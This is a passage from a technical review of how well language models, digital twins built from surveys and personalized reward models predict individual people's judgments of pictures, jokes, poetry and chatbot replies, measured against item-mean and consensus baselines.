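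Orlikowski and colleagues found that the demographic facts in the first test had helped mainly with raters whose combination of facts was unique. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, so the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in their forties.

Neither test used each item's mean rating as a baseline. But in the second, training could include other people's ratings of the same texts, so the text-only version could have learned each text's approximate average rating. Adding demographic facts to the text gave no useful improvement.

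### A model trained to read profiles of picture raters

The best case for profiles comes from a model built to use them. Most methods for predicting a person's picture ratings need that person's earlier ratings, which a new user doesn't have. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Zero-shot Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Profile-aware Multimodal LLM*, use the person's profile instead. They keep a language model fixed and train extra components that control which visual information it receives. *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* points out that this is a different test from giving a profile to a model that wasn't trained to use one. Training could reveal links between profiles and particular kinds of pictures that the audit's regressions could not represent.

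Wang and colleagues evaluate their model on PARA and LAPIS by calculating a correlation for each user. Ryu and Yanaka's results showed that a model can score well on this measure by predicting only each item's average rating. An improvement over earlier models could therefore come from better estimates of those averages, even if the profile contributed nothing.

Two comparisons could show what the profile adds. One would calculate the same correlations using each item's mean rating as the prediction. The other would swap profiles between users and check whether the predictions got worse. The test users would also have to be absent from the training data, because otherwise a profile could work as an identifying number here too. PARA has only 438 raters, and five personality scores combined with age, gender and education probably single out almost every one of them.

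### Learning from a person's choices and explanations

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model gains from a person's own judgments. The 32 participants, all professional data annotators, compared pairs of chatbot replies and said which was more helpful or more harmless, or that the two were equal. Each person made 100 judgments per task, for a total of 4,200. Afterward, they watched replays of their screen activity and explained each decision aloud.

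The researchers set aside 60 of each person's judgments for testing and took examples from the other 40. A language model received one, two, four or eight examples, sometimes with the person's explanations or a log of their clicks and scrolling. It first predicted whether the person would have a preference and, if so, which reply they would prefer. Combining four models, four kinds of examples and four numbers of examples gave 64 configurations per task.

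| Information given to the model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Own judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Own judgments and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Own judgments and screen activity | 45.7% | 49.2% |

The figures are averages across models and, where examples were given, across different numbers of examples. Explanations helped most, but each took about five minutes to collect, while a judgment took less than a minute. Accuracy leveled off after four examples, much as Abe and colleagues found with photographs.

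The most widely quoted result is a gain of 9.9 percentage points on the harmlessness task. It comes from the best configuration, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight judgments and explanations, and is measured against the same model without them. The gain on helpfulness was 5.8 points. Averaged over all configurations, the gains were only 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. After correcting for the number of configurations tested, He and colleagues found significant gains in three of the 64 on harmlessness and none on helpfulness.

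The small average gain seems to come partly from the examples being the person's own. In a control that used other annotators' examples instead, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. With a single example, the person's own judgments had no advantage on harmlessness, but with eight the advantage was about four points on both tasks.

The system still did not reliably beat always predicting the person's most frequent answer, which requires no language model. On judgments where at least two of the three annotators agreed, the system averaged 49.0% accuracy for harmlessness, compared with 50.2% for that simple guess, and 52.7% for helpfulness, compared with 46.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

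### Did it beat the consensus?

For choices like these, the equivalent of the item mean is the majority answer. He and colleagues report that it matched the person's own answer 79.8% of the time for harmlessness and 76.7% for helpfulness. Both figures are far above the system's results, but the comparison is unfair because the majority of three annotators includes the person being predicted.

A fairer version uses only the other two annotators and picks one of their answers at random if they differ. Its accuracy follows from the published figures. Let d be the share of judgments that differ from the three-person majority, which is 20.2% for harmlessness and 23.3% for helpfulness. Each two-to-one split contains one such judgment out of three, so 3d of the pairs are split and the rest are unanimous. The fairer baseline is always right on unanimous pairs. On a split pair, it is wrong about the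 person in the minority and right half the time about the other two people, or one time in three overall:

accuracy = (1 − 3d) + 3d × 1/3 = 1 − 2d

This gives about 60% for harmlessness and 53% for helpfulness, compared with the system's 49% and 53%. Two other people's answers therefore predicted a person's choice better than the system did on harmlessness and about equally well on helpfulness. The calculation somewhat favors the consensus baseline because it leaves out pairs on which all three annotators gave different answers. Even so, these results provide no evidence that the typical configuration beat that baseline.

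He and colleagues place more weight on the cases in which a person disagreed with the majority. In those cases, the system predicted the person's exact answer 37% of the time for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness, while predicting the majority's answer is always wrong. But random guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so this is only slight evidence that the system captured why people disagreed.

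### Reviews tell a model more than scores alone

Many people explain their ratings in online reviews. In *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, Ryu and Yanaka (2025) gave eight language models five of a person's earlier ratings, with or without the accompanying reviews, and had them predict a sixth rating. The ratings were for recipes, books and films, with films rated from 1 to 10.

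Adding the reviews raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. For OpenAI's o3 on films, it rose from 0.34 to 0.49. The main comparator was the average of the person's five earlier ratings. The table gives root-mean-square errors, which penalize large mistakes more heavily than mean absolute error does:

| Prediction | Films | Recipes | Books |
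|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with ratings only | 2.35 | 0.79 | 1.36 |
| o3 with ratings and reviews | 2.05 | 0.73 | 1.20 |
| Average of the person's earlier ratings | 2.24 | 0.65 | 1.13 |

When given reviews, o3 predicted film ratings more accurately than the person's average rating did. None of the eight models beat the average on recipes or books, because most people gave those items very high scores and their average was already a good guess.

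Ryu and Yanaka did not test the item mean, the average rating other people gave a film. A model could beat a person's own average without understanding their taste, because that average contains no information about the film. For example, it could recognize a famous film from its plot summary and use the film's reputation. The closest baseline to the item mean was matrix factorization, a form of collaborative filtering. Its error on films was 2.09, slightly higher than o3's, but it ordered the ratings better, with a correlation of 0.56. Knowing how other people had rated a film apparently helped at least as much as having five of the person's reviews.

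Adding a person's reviews improved predictions for the same films, which the films' reputations cannot explain. To check that the content of the reviews mattered, Ryu and Yanaka replaced them with other people's while keeping the person's scores. Two smaller models then did worse than with no reviews. This shows that the models used the text, but it may exaggerate the value of knowing the person, because the replacement reviews no longer matched the films or the scores. A better test would give the model a stranger's complete set of films, scores and reviews.

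The same study compared reviews with a general description of taste. Two models condensed each person's five reviews into a short statement of what the person liked, such as complex plots with suspense. Predictions from this statement alone were clearly worse than predictions from the reviews and scores. The statement leaves out details such as how much the person minds a sentimental ending in an otherwise good thriller. It also leaves out the scores, which show how harshly or generously the person rates, and this may explain some of the loss. A person's own account of their taste might work better than one written by a model.

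### Predicting which lines of poetry inspire someone

In *Computational Modeling of Artistic Inspiration*, Sahu and Vechtomova came closest to testing how much a person's own judgments help predict their response to art made of words. Ten people who write or perform judged the same 200 short lines of AI-generated poetry. The researchers converted the judgments into two labels, "inspiring" and "not inspiring."

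A language model, Llama 3 70B, scored each line for qualities such as imagery, emotional force and cliché, and an older model measured how predictable the words were. The system recorded these qualities word by word to represent how a line developed. For each person, a small neural network then learned from about 150 of their labels how they responded to the qualities. On the remaining 50 or so lines, the networks were right 79.0% of the time on average, compared with 61.1% for always guessing the person's more common label.

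The study does not include the item mean, but its agreement figures limit how well the item mean could do. Two participants gave a line the same label 61.5% of the time on average. (Sahu and Vechtomova report 65.3%, a figure that matches their data only if it includes each person's perfect agreement with themselves.) With two possible labels and an agreement rate of a,

best possible accuracy without knowing the person ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

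For a = 0.615, the limit is 74%. The networks exceeded it by five points, so they probably learned something about individuals, though not necessarily their taste in poetry. Two of the ten people gave their more common label to at least 70% of the lines, and a network that combined the consensus with such habits could also exceed 74%. The five-point margin is also uncertain, because there were only about 50 test lines per person.

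Sahu and Vechtomova also tried few-shot prompting on a larger set of 3,025 lines they had labeled themselves. Given 450 inspiring and 450 uninspiring examples, Llama 3 was right 75% of the time for one researcher and 70% for the other. A small program trained on about 2,400 labels reached 92% and 87%. Some of this difference comes from the larger number of labels. The prompts may also have mixed the two researchers' labels, which matched on only 63% of the 200 lines they both labeled. The result still fits the pattern for photographs, where models that could score pictures well made poor use of a list of someone's ratings.

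### What one rating is worth

Suppose Ana and Ben are both 30, have university degrees and are very interested in art. A program that uses only these facts must make the same predictions for both. At best, it can predict the average taste of people who share their profile. Ana's rating of an abstract painting reflects everything that shaped her taste, including influences that no dataset records. Her rating also contains noise, but collecting more ratings from her reduces it.

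The LAPIS figures allow a rough comparison. Let s be the person signal's share of the variance in deviations, about 0.19. If we know n of a person's deviations and the remaining variation is unrelated from one painting to the next, they should explain this share of the variance in the person's other deviations:

share explained = s × n × s / (1 + (n − 1) × s)

One rating explains about 4%, five explain 10%, and 20 explain 16%. The most predictive fact in the LAPIS profiles, how interested someone is in art, explained 1.8%. By this estimate, a single rating explains about twice as much as that fact, provided other people have rated the same painting so that we know its mean.

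Richer descriptions may narrow their gap with ratings. Researchers can test this with digital twins built from long surveys, although the interviews in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* barely improved predictions for photographs. A weak profile may be all that is available for a new user who has rated nothing, but asking for a few ratings will usually help more than asking for age and education.

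### How much of the gain is use of the scale?

The 4%, 10% and 16% measure only how well we can predict the person signal, such as Ana's tendency to rate most paintings above their average. Knowing this tendency makes her predicted scores more accurate, but it doesn't help choose a painting for her because it raises every prediction by the same amount.

In the experiment with chatbot replies, much of the improvement may have been of this kind. On the harmlessness task, people called the two replies equal 44% of the time, while the models did so 1% to 2% of the time without examples and 10% to 20% with them. Without examples, no model matched one annotator's answers more than 18% of the time. With that person's own examples, each model averaged between 40% and 63%. This annotator probably called the replies equal most of the time, since the models almost never did so without examples, and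 the examples probably helped mainly by making the models give that answer more often. He and colleagues also found that people who often called replies equal on one task tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73 among ten people), but people who were easier to predict on one task were not consistently easier to predict on the other.

A person's rating habits are unlikely to fully explain why their own examples help. When the prompt contained more than one example, He and colleagues balanced preferences and ties, so the mix did not directly reveal how often the person chose each. The person's own examples still worked better than other people's.

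After accounting for rating habits, a person's own ratings helped with artworks but hardly at all with photographs, according to the within-person correlations reported earlier. The experiments with chatbot replies, reviews and poetry don't isolate the effect of rating habits because none of them tested the baseline that combines the item mean with the person's average deviation.

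## Do digital twins built from long surveys and interviews predict individuals better?

The profiles in the last section's experiments contained only a few facts about each person. A digital twin can be built from hundreds of a person's answers or a long interview, which might capture influences on taste that a profile leaves out. Two early studies reported that twins reproduce people's answers 85% and 88% as accurately as people reproduce their own. Later work found that predicting the typical answer for everyone can match the 88% figure. The extra information only slightly improves predictions of how people differ from one another.

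### How researchers calculated 85% and 88%

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The score is a ratio:

relative accuracy = twin's accuracy / accuracy of the person's own repeated answers

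If Ana repeats 80% of her answers and her twin matches 68% of them, the twin scores 85%.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that the interview data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews and the survey overlapped. If Ana told the interviewer how she votes, her twin could name her party by repeating what she said. Park and colleagues also found a fairly high correlation between twins and people, but they calculated it across questions within each person. As in the example of the three jokes, a model can raise that kind of correlation by predicting which items most people rate highly.

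The 88% comes from *Twin-2K-500*. Its 2,058 participants, a representative sample of Americans, spent almost two and a half hours answering questions in early 2025. The survey included 279 questions about personality, 85 about cognitive ability and 34 about economic preferences, such as willingness to take risks. A final session repeated 88 questions from 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on judgment. The twins predicted the answers to these questions from the rest of the survey.

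The researchers scored yes-or-no questions as right or wrong, and the others with the "accuracy" measure from the example of the three jokes. People's repeated answers scored 81.7% on average and the twins' predictions scored about 72%, a ratio of 88%.

When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test, the item-mean baseline scored 75.6%, higher than the twins' 72.7% but lower than the 81.6% for people's repeated answers.

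### Nineteen new studies with the same people

Peng and colleagues, based mainly at Columbia University, invited the same participants to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how fair people considered a hotel fee and whether they would apply for a job. Each twin received the person's complete survey record, about 128,000 characters, and then answered the same questions as the person. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

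| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full survey record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a prompt with no personal information, and its advantage over demographic facts was not statistically significant. The benefit is clearer in the correlations, which Peng and colleagues calculated separately for each outcome so that predicting the average answer would not raise a twin's score. The model without personal information scored above zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question. Still, a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people.

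Correlation can rise without much change in accuracy because a model can rank people correctly and still miss their exact answers, as with the three jokes. For example, when people rated how much they felt a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In a study of fees, the average fairness rating was almost the same for people (3.28 out of 7) and twins (3.27), but people's ratings were spread twice as widely. The twins exaggerated some other differences. Conservatives were less willing than liberals to support price regulation, and the link between ideology and support was at least twice as strong among the twins as among people.

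The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Peng and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward these groups, perhaps because such people are more common in the training data. The difference could also arise because these people give more typical answers. The item-mean baseline would then also be more accurate for them, which one could check with the published data.

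### What the new studies found about taste

None of the 19 studies was designed to test judgments of beauty or humor, but a few tested similar judgments. Across the project, the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was lower on questions that called for a positive or negative evaluation, as questions about beauty and humor do.

The study closest to visual taste asked 200 people to choose between minimalist and more crowded interiors. People saw photographs of two apartments and two wardrobes, and read descriptions of two bedrooms and two home offices. The twins read descriptions of all four pairs. People also answered 12 questions about minimalism, on matters such as owning few things. Their scores correlated with their preferences for the minimalist interiors at 0.44 to 0.56, compared with 0.57 to 0.65 among the twins.

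These figures show that both people and twins chose interiors consistent with their questionnaire scores. They do not show how well each twin predicted its own person's choices. The twins did have unusually relevant information, because the original survey had included the same questionnaire. People's scores from the two occasions, four and a half months apart, correlated at 0.75. If the earlier scores were related to the choices only through the later ones, we could multiply the two correlations:

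0.75 × 0.44 = 0.33 and 0.75 × 0.56 = 0.42

Measured by correlation, 12 questions about a relevant preference might predict someone's taste in interiors about twice as well as the full record predicted the average outcome. The twins were less reliable about how much people liked minimalism, rating the minimalist bedroom 5.5 out of 7 on average, while people rated it 4.4.

The twins did worse in the study of creativity. Participants rated the creativity of 20 ideas for health apps, and Peng and colleagues compared each idea's average rating from people with its average rating from twins. The correlation was 0.11 for ideas written by people and 0.10 for ideas written by twins, and neither was statistically significant. The twins therefore failed to predict even which ideas people found creative on average.

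Noise in the human ratings is probably not the main reason. About 20 people rated each idea in each version of the study. If ratings of a single idea have a standard deviation of around 1.2 points, chance alone would make the averages vary by about 0.27 points. The actual averages for ideas written by people varied by 0.53, so raters agreed to some extent about which ideas were better. The twins' averages varied by only 0.22.

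The same twins were much better at predicting average answers to different questions. Across 133 questions from the project, Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between the twins' average answers and people's. A model can therefore predict that most people value honest managers and dislike hidden fees without being able to predict which of 200 app ideas they will find original. Judging beauty and humor is like rating the app ideas, because people answer the same question about many items of one kind.

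In a study of storytelling, 250 people each read chapters from two of 16 stories and predicted how positive and how energetic the next chapter would be. The digital twins' predictions correlated with people's at 0.55 for positivity and 0.38 for energy, although the study's discussion gives 0.42 for both. These correlations are high by the project's standards, but they combine predictions about different stories. People who have just read about a funeral will expect a sadder chapter than people who have read about a wedding, so much of the correlation may reflect differences between stories rather than between readers. The study also measured what people expected rather than what they enjoyed.

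A fourth study examined which articles people and their twins would share on social media. An entertaining headline had the largest effect on people's choices. It had a much smaller effect on the twins' choices, equal to that of the number of likes. The article's political leaning affected the twins' choices far more than people's.

### The item mean beat the models in four datasets

Ahn and colleagues tested published models on four datasets, including the two above. The third, ANES, is a survey about the 2016 US election, and the predictions for it came from GPT-3, a much older model. The fourth, SocSci210, combines 210 social science experiments. The model used for it had been fine-tuned on 170 of them and was tested on the other 40.

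| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | Variance in deviations explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia studies | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| *Twin-2K-500* | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| ANES | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The baseline did better every time, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. But it relied on the item mean, which can be calculated only when other people have already answered the item, so it could not be used for a completely new question.

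The last column avoids this problem by removing the item mean. The models captured some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly shuffled the Columbia predictions among participants 10,000 times, the predictions never explained more than 0.04% of the variance, compared with 4.4% when matched to the right people.

The highest figure, for ANES, comes mainly from the questions about political ideology and party identification, where GPT-3 explained 21% and 19% of the variance between people. It explained only 5% of the variance in interest in politics and 0.05% in patriotism.

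Correlations across people were similarly weak in other tests of survey-based twins. Ahn and colleagues cite a test by Wang, Hunt and colleagues in which the median correlation was 0.03, and one by Stojanov in which the average ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, depending on what the model knew about each person.

### Twins recovered about a tenth of the individual signal

From the repeated questions in *Twin-2K-500*, Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations was stable over about four weeks, so low scores don't mean that the deviations are mostly noise. The person signal accounted for 6.4 percentage points of the stable variance, and the person-by-item signal for the other 54.8.

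They then measured how much of each signal a prediction could explain. As a reference, they used each person's earlier answer to the same question, which the twins never received.

| Part of the deviation | Recovered by the twin | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 32% | 88% |
| Person-by-item signal | 10% | 58% |

The twins were better at capturing people's general tendency to answer high or low than their views on particular questions. But most of the stable differences between people were in those views.

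The 58% is lower than 100% because the earlier answer also contains noise. After removing each person's average, the variance in one set of answers consists of 54.8 parts stable signal and 37.5 parts noise. A single answer should therefore recover about

54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5) = 59%

of the stable signal, close to the 58% that Ahn and colleagues measured. By the formula for averaging ratings, two earlier answers would recover nearly three quarters. So 58% is not a limit on what anyone could know about a person. But earlier answers to the same question are useless for predicting questions that the person has never answered, which is the purpose of a twin.

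### Longer records and newer models helped only a little

In the Columbia studies, GPT-4.1 at its least random setting explained 0.1% of the variance with no personal information, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. For the person-by-item signal alone, the 14 demographic facts recovered 3.1 percentage points, nearly three quarters of the 4.3 recovered by the full record of hundreds of answers. Similar facts barely helped predict picture ratings, perhaps because age, income and politics have more to do with questions about work, prices and government than with pictures.

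Other models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, explained 2.2% to 3.4%. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro because they ran at settings that allowed more randomness, and GPT-4.1 explained only 3.1% at its default setting. The newer models in the comparison had no clear advantage. All of the models date from 2025, though, so the results don't show what the stronger models of 2026 can do.

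### Fine-tuning made twins more varied but less accurate about individuals

Two research groups had fine-tuned models on participants' own survey answers, and Ahn and colleagues compared each model with its original version. Fine-tuning reduced the recovered person-by-item signal from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points in the Columbia studies and from 5.7 to 0.5 in *Twin-2K-500*. The fine-tuned models' average answers also matched people's less closely.

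Fine-tuning the Columbia twins made their answers vary more like people's, raising the spread on a typical question from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the added differences mostly did not match the differences between the real people. For example, if Ana loves a joke and Ben hates it, a model that predicts the reverse gets the amount of disagreement right but is wrong about both people.

The training method may explain part of the failure. Peng and colleagues gave the model a survey with every answer hidden and trained it to produce one participant's complete set of answers. This could teach the model how answers within a survey relate to each other, but it did not train the model for the test, which was to read a completed survey and then answer questions from an unrelated study. The model also became worse at following instructions. The other group used only 500 participants and describes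 its fine-tuning as light. These two results therefore don't show that fine-tuning fails in general.

In SocSci210, training one version of the model to imitate people's answers did not help it with questions from new studies. It explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations in the studies used for training, but only 0.7% in the 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, explained 1.5% in the training studies and 1.8% in the new ones. Similarly, Orlikowski and colleagues found that what a model learned about familiar raters did not help with new people.

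### Why politics was easier to predict

The average recovery of a tenth hides large differences between questions. Ahn and colleagues divided the repeated questions into three sets. Ten asked whether participants supported a policy, and ten asked them to guess what share of the public supported it. The other 29 came from experiments on judgment, such as rating the risks and benefits of bicycles. The table gives percentages of the variance in deviations within each set:

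| Questions | Stable person-by-item signal | Recovered by the twin | Recovered by earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Guesses about public support | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The twins recovered roughly a quarter of the available signal on people's own policy views, but less than a hundredth on the other 29 questions. People's views on those questions were nearly as stable, so noise cannot explain the difference.

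The records included each person's party and political ideology. These are good predictors of which policies someone supports, but much weaker predictors of how dangerous they consider a bicycle or how much public support they think those same policies have. Comparing the two policy judgments is harder because people rated their own support on a five-point scale but guessed public support from 0 to 100.

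A survey record may therefore help mainly when it contains information closely related to the question. The study of interiors fits this pattern, since the twins had each person's answers about minimalism. But there is another possible explanation for the difference between question sets. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how conservatives and liberals differ on policy, but there may be much less about how, for instance, anxiety relates to judgments of risk. If so, the records could contain useful information that the model can't use.

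### Do the records lack information, or does the model fail to use it?

Ahn and colleagues gave the same records to a much simpler program, a ridge regression, which predicts an answer as a weighted sum of other answers and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting too many coincidences. For each question, they trained a regression on some participants and tested it on others. The regressions explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations in *Twin-2K-500*, compared with 5.3% for the language model. In the Columbia studies, they explained 9.0%, compared with 4.4%.

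The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other people's answers to the question it was predicting. If anxious people tended to rate bicycles as riskier, the regression could capture that pattern. The language model had to infer from general knowledge which of several hundred answers mattered. Ahn and colleagues therefore treat the regression as a measure of what the records contain rather than a fair comparison with the language model.

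As a rough guide, we can divide the 61.2% of stable variance in *Twin-2K-500* into three parts:

- The language model explained about 5 points.
- The regression explained about 10 points more.
- Neither explained the remaining 46 points.

Both explanations have some support. The model used only about a third of the information that a simple program found in the records. But even that program left three quarters of the stable variance unexplained, so better use of the same records might not be enough.

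The 46 points could reflect patterns too complex for a weighted sum to capture. Peng and colleagues looked for such patterns by training XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, on up to 650 participants' answers to each question in the Columbia studies. Its average correlation stayed below 0.29, equivalent to about 8% of the variance and close to the regression's 9.0%. Two quite different methods found similarly little information, though data from more participants might reveal further patterns.

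In the same experiment, the twins predicted people about as well, measured by correlation, as an XGBoost model trained on around 180 participants' answers to the question being predicted. On accuracy, they matched a model trained on only about 75 participants. Because a twin can make a prediction before anyone has answered the question, it could be useful for a new joke or picture, where neither an item mean nor collaborative filtering is available.

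### How far do these results apply to beauty and humor?

Taste in pictures seems to have about as much stable, item-specific variation to predict as survey answers do. In the retest by Leder and colleagues, the person-by-item signal made up about 57% of the variance in deviations for abstract paintings and 48% for faces, excluding differences between sessions. The figure for the survey questions was 55%. The amount for jokes is unknown because the studies of humor lack a suitable retest.

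The records are less suitable for predicting taste. Apart from the questions about minimalism, *Twin-2K-500* contains almost nothing about what people find beautiful, and it has no listed measure of humor. It measures openness to experience and the need to feel unique, which might be related to liking abstract art or odd jokes, but regressions found nothing useful in the personality scores of photograph raters in the PARA dataset. A twin built from this survey would probably do about as badly on pictures and jokes as it did on the 29 questions about judgment, and worse than it did on policy.

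A survey about taste might do better if it asked, for example, which comedians a person likes, whether puns annoy them and what they have hung on their walls. The results for policies and interiors make this plausible, but an interview about aesthetic preferences barely improved predictions in the photograph experiment by Abe and colleagues. People may be less able to describe what they respond to in a picture than to describe their politics. In that case, having them rate a few pictures would help more than asking them many questions about pictures.

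In one of the Columbia studies, about a quarter of the 1,003 participants rated how funny or entertaining a news headline was, but each rated only one, as a warm-up. Asking everyone in the existing panel to rate 50 jokes and 50 paintings twice would show how much of each person's taste the survey record can predict and how much a few ratings add. Only the Columbia group could easily run this study, because it keeps the participants' identities private.

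## Should an AI assistant be fitted to each user's predicted taste?

Fitting an assistant to each user makes sense if users want different things and the assistant can tell who wants what. People clearly do want different things from art and jokes, but assistants are poor at predicting what each person wants. A careful test with real people's choices found that modeling the individual gave no reliable gain for chatbot replies, and the gain for AI-generated images was small. Even if an assistant could predict a user's taste accurately, whether it should aim for what the user will like is a separate question.

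### How taste becomes a training signal

Developers train assistants partly on people's choices. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score any reply, and further training pushes the assistant toward replies with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

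chance of preferring a to b = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two outputs. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

An ordinary reward model uses the same r for everybody. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, a project of Meta and the University of Washington, give each user u a separate reward:

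r(u, a) = w1(u) × f1(a) + w2(u) × f2(a) + … + wK(u) × fK(a)

As in Higashi's model of picture ratings, the features f1 to fK are the same for all users and only the weights differ. This is called low-rank reward modeling. It uses a few numbers per person in place of a table of everyone's reward for every possible reply, which would be too large to build. The program learns the features from many users' choices, so nobody has to name them. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far fewer choices than learning the features.

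*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) proposed nearly the same design. Unlike Bose and colleagues, Barreto and colleagues allow negative weights.

### Two people who want opposite things

Suppose an assistant makes pictures for Ana, who prefers figurative art, and Chloe, who prefers abstract art. Both like a polished picture. Abstraction runs from −1 (fully figurative) to +1 (fully abstract), and their rewards are

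Ana: polish − 2 × abstraction

Chloe: polish + 2 × abstraction

| Picture | Polish | Abstraction | Ana's reward | Chloe's reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Ana's and Chloe's weights on abstraction cancel out in the average reward, so only polish counts, and an assistant trained on that reward would learn to make pictures like C. Yet Ana would choose B over C 82% of the time, and Chloe would choose A over C just as often. A single reward model fitted to their pooled choices would also rank C first, because C would win 55% of its comparisons with each of A and B.

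C would be a sensible compromise for a poster in an office that Ana and Chloe share, but an assistant that makes a new picture for each request doesn't need to compromise.

If weights cannot be negative, a single abstraction feature cannot represent both women's tastes. The model needs one feature for "abstract" and another for "figurative." Eldagla, Rane and colleagues showed this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), using simulated users with opposing tastes. With one feature, the method of Bose and colleagues was right 51% of the time, while a version that allowed negative weights was right 89% of the time. With two features, the two methods were about equally accurate.

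### Real users have gained little so far

Bose and colleagues reported a large benefit from personalization on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries chose between chatbot replies. Their method predicted 71% of choices correctly, compared with 62.5% for one reward model fitted to everyone.

Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the published code. It stored each chosen reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could recognize the rejected reply by its punctuation. Fixing this lowered the method's accuracy in their rerun from about 98% to 59%, no better than an existing reward model with no personalization. They write that the bug had affected the published figures, according to their correspondence with Bose and colleagues.

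Eldagla and colleagues then tried a method of their own, which splits each user's weights in two:

user's weights = shared weights + personal deviation

Setting the personal deviations to zero leaves an impersonal model trained on the same data, so comparing the two versions measures what the personal part adds. The test on Community Alignment, another collection of chatbot choices, included 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared weights raised accuracy from 64% to 67%. The personal deviations changed it by less than a tenth of a point, with no improvement even for people with more than 200 comparisons. For new users, deviations learned from five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Personal deviations showed no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

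These people may still have had individual tastes. When the researchers planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data, the method found them, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But they planted the preferences directly in the numbers an existing reward model uses to represent each reply. That model had learned a single standard for everyone, and this training did little to make it represent qualities that some people like and others dislike. Barreto and colleagues saw a similar problem with simulated users, where adapting features to a user brought no improvement if the features had been learned without distinguishing between raters.

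Fitting a model more closely to one user can also make it perform worse. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports that, for writing product reviews, a reward model trained on one user's data was worse at selecting drafts than one trained on everyone's.

The results for images are somewhat better. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,000 AI-generated images from some 200 people. They trained a model to predict each person's ratings, then used it to rewrite image prompts for six of them. These people compared the resulting images without knowing how the researchers had made them. Converted from the published scores, which use the Elo scale known from chess, the results imply these win rates:

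| Comparison | First image wins |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the viewer vs. original image | 57% |
| Fitted to another user vs. original image | 53% |
| Fitted to the viewer vs. fitted to another user | 54% |

Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from making images that people in general liked more. The six people were also in the training data.

When people disagreed about which of two images was better, the model predicted a person's preference correctly 61% of the time for known users and 55% for new ones. Maerten and colleagues compare these results with 50% for guessing, which is the right baseline only if each image was preferred by the same number of people. Otherwise, a model could beat 50% by predicting the majority's preference.

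### Simulated users assume part of the answer

Studying real users is expensive, so researchers often simulate them. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) combined ten existing reward models using random weights. Each combination serves as one simulated user, who judges eight replies to each of 10,402 prompts. These users disagree a lot, and the most popular reply won a majority of their votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% when a reward model judged on behalf of people based on written descriptions of them.

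Zollo and colleagues say they do not claim to depict human behavior faithfully. As a group, their simulated users held opinions fairly close to those of the American public, but a population can have the right mix of opinions without any member resembling a real person. The users are also easy for low-rank methods to model, because each user's preferences are a weighted sum of a few shared rewards. On the most varied set of these users, Bose and colleagues reached 94% accuracy, against 86% for a single reward model, which shows that their method can recover such a structure where it exists. The simulated users also never contradict themselves, unlike people, who often do.

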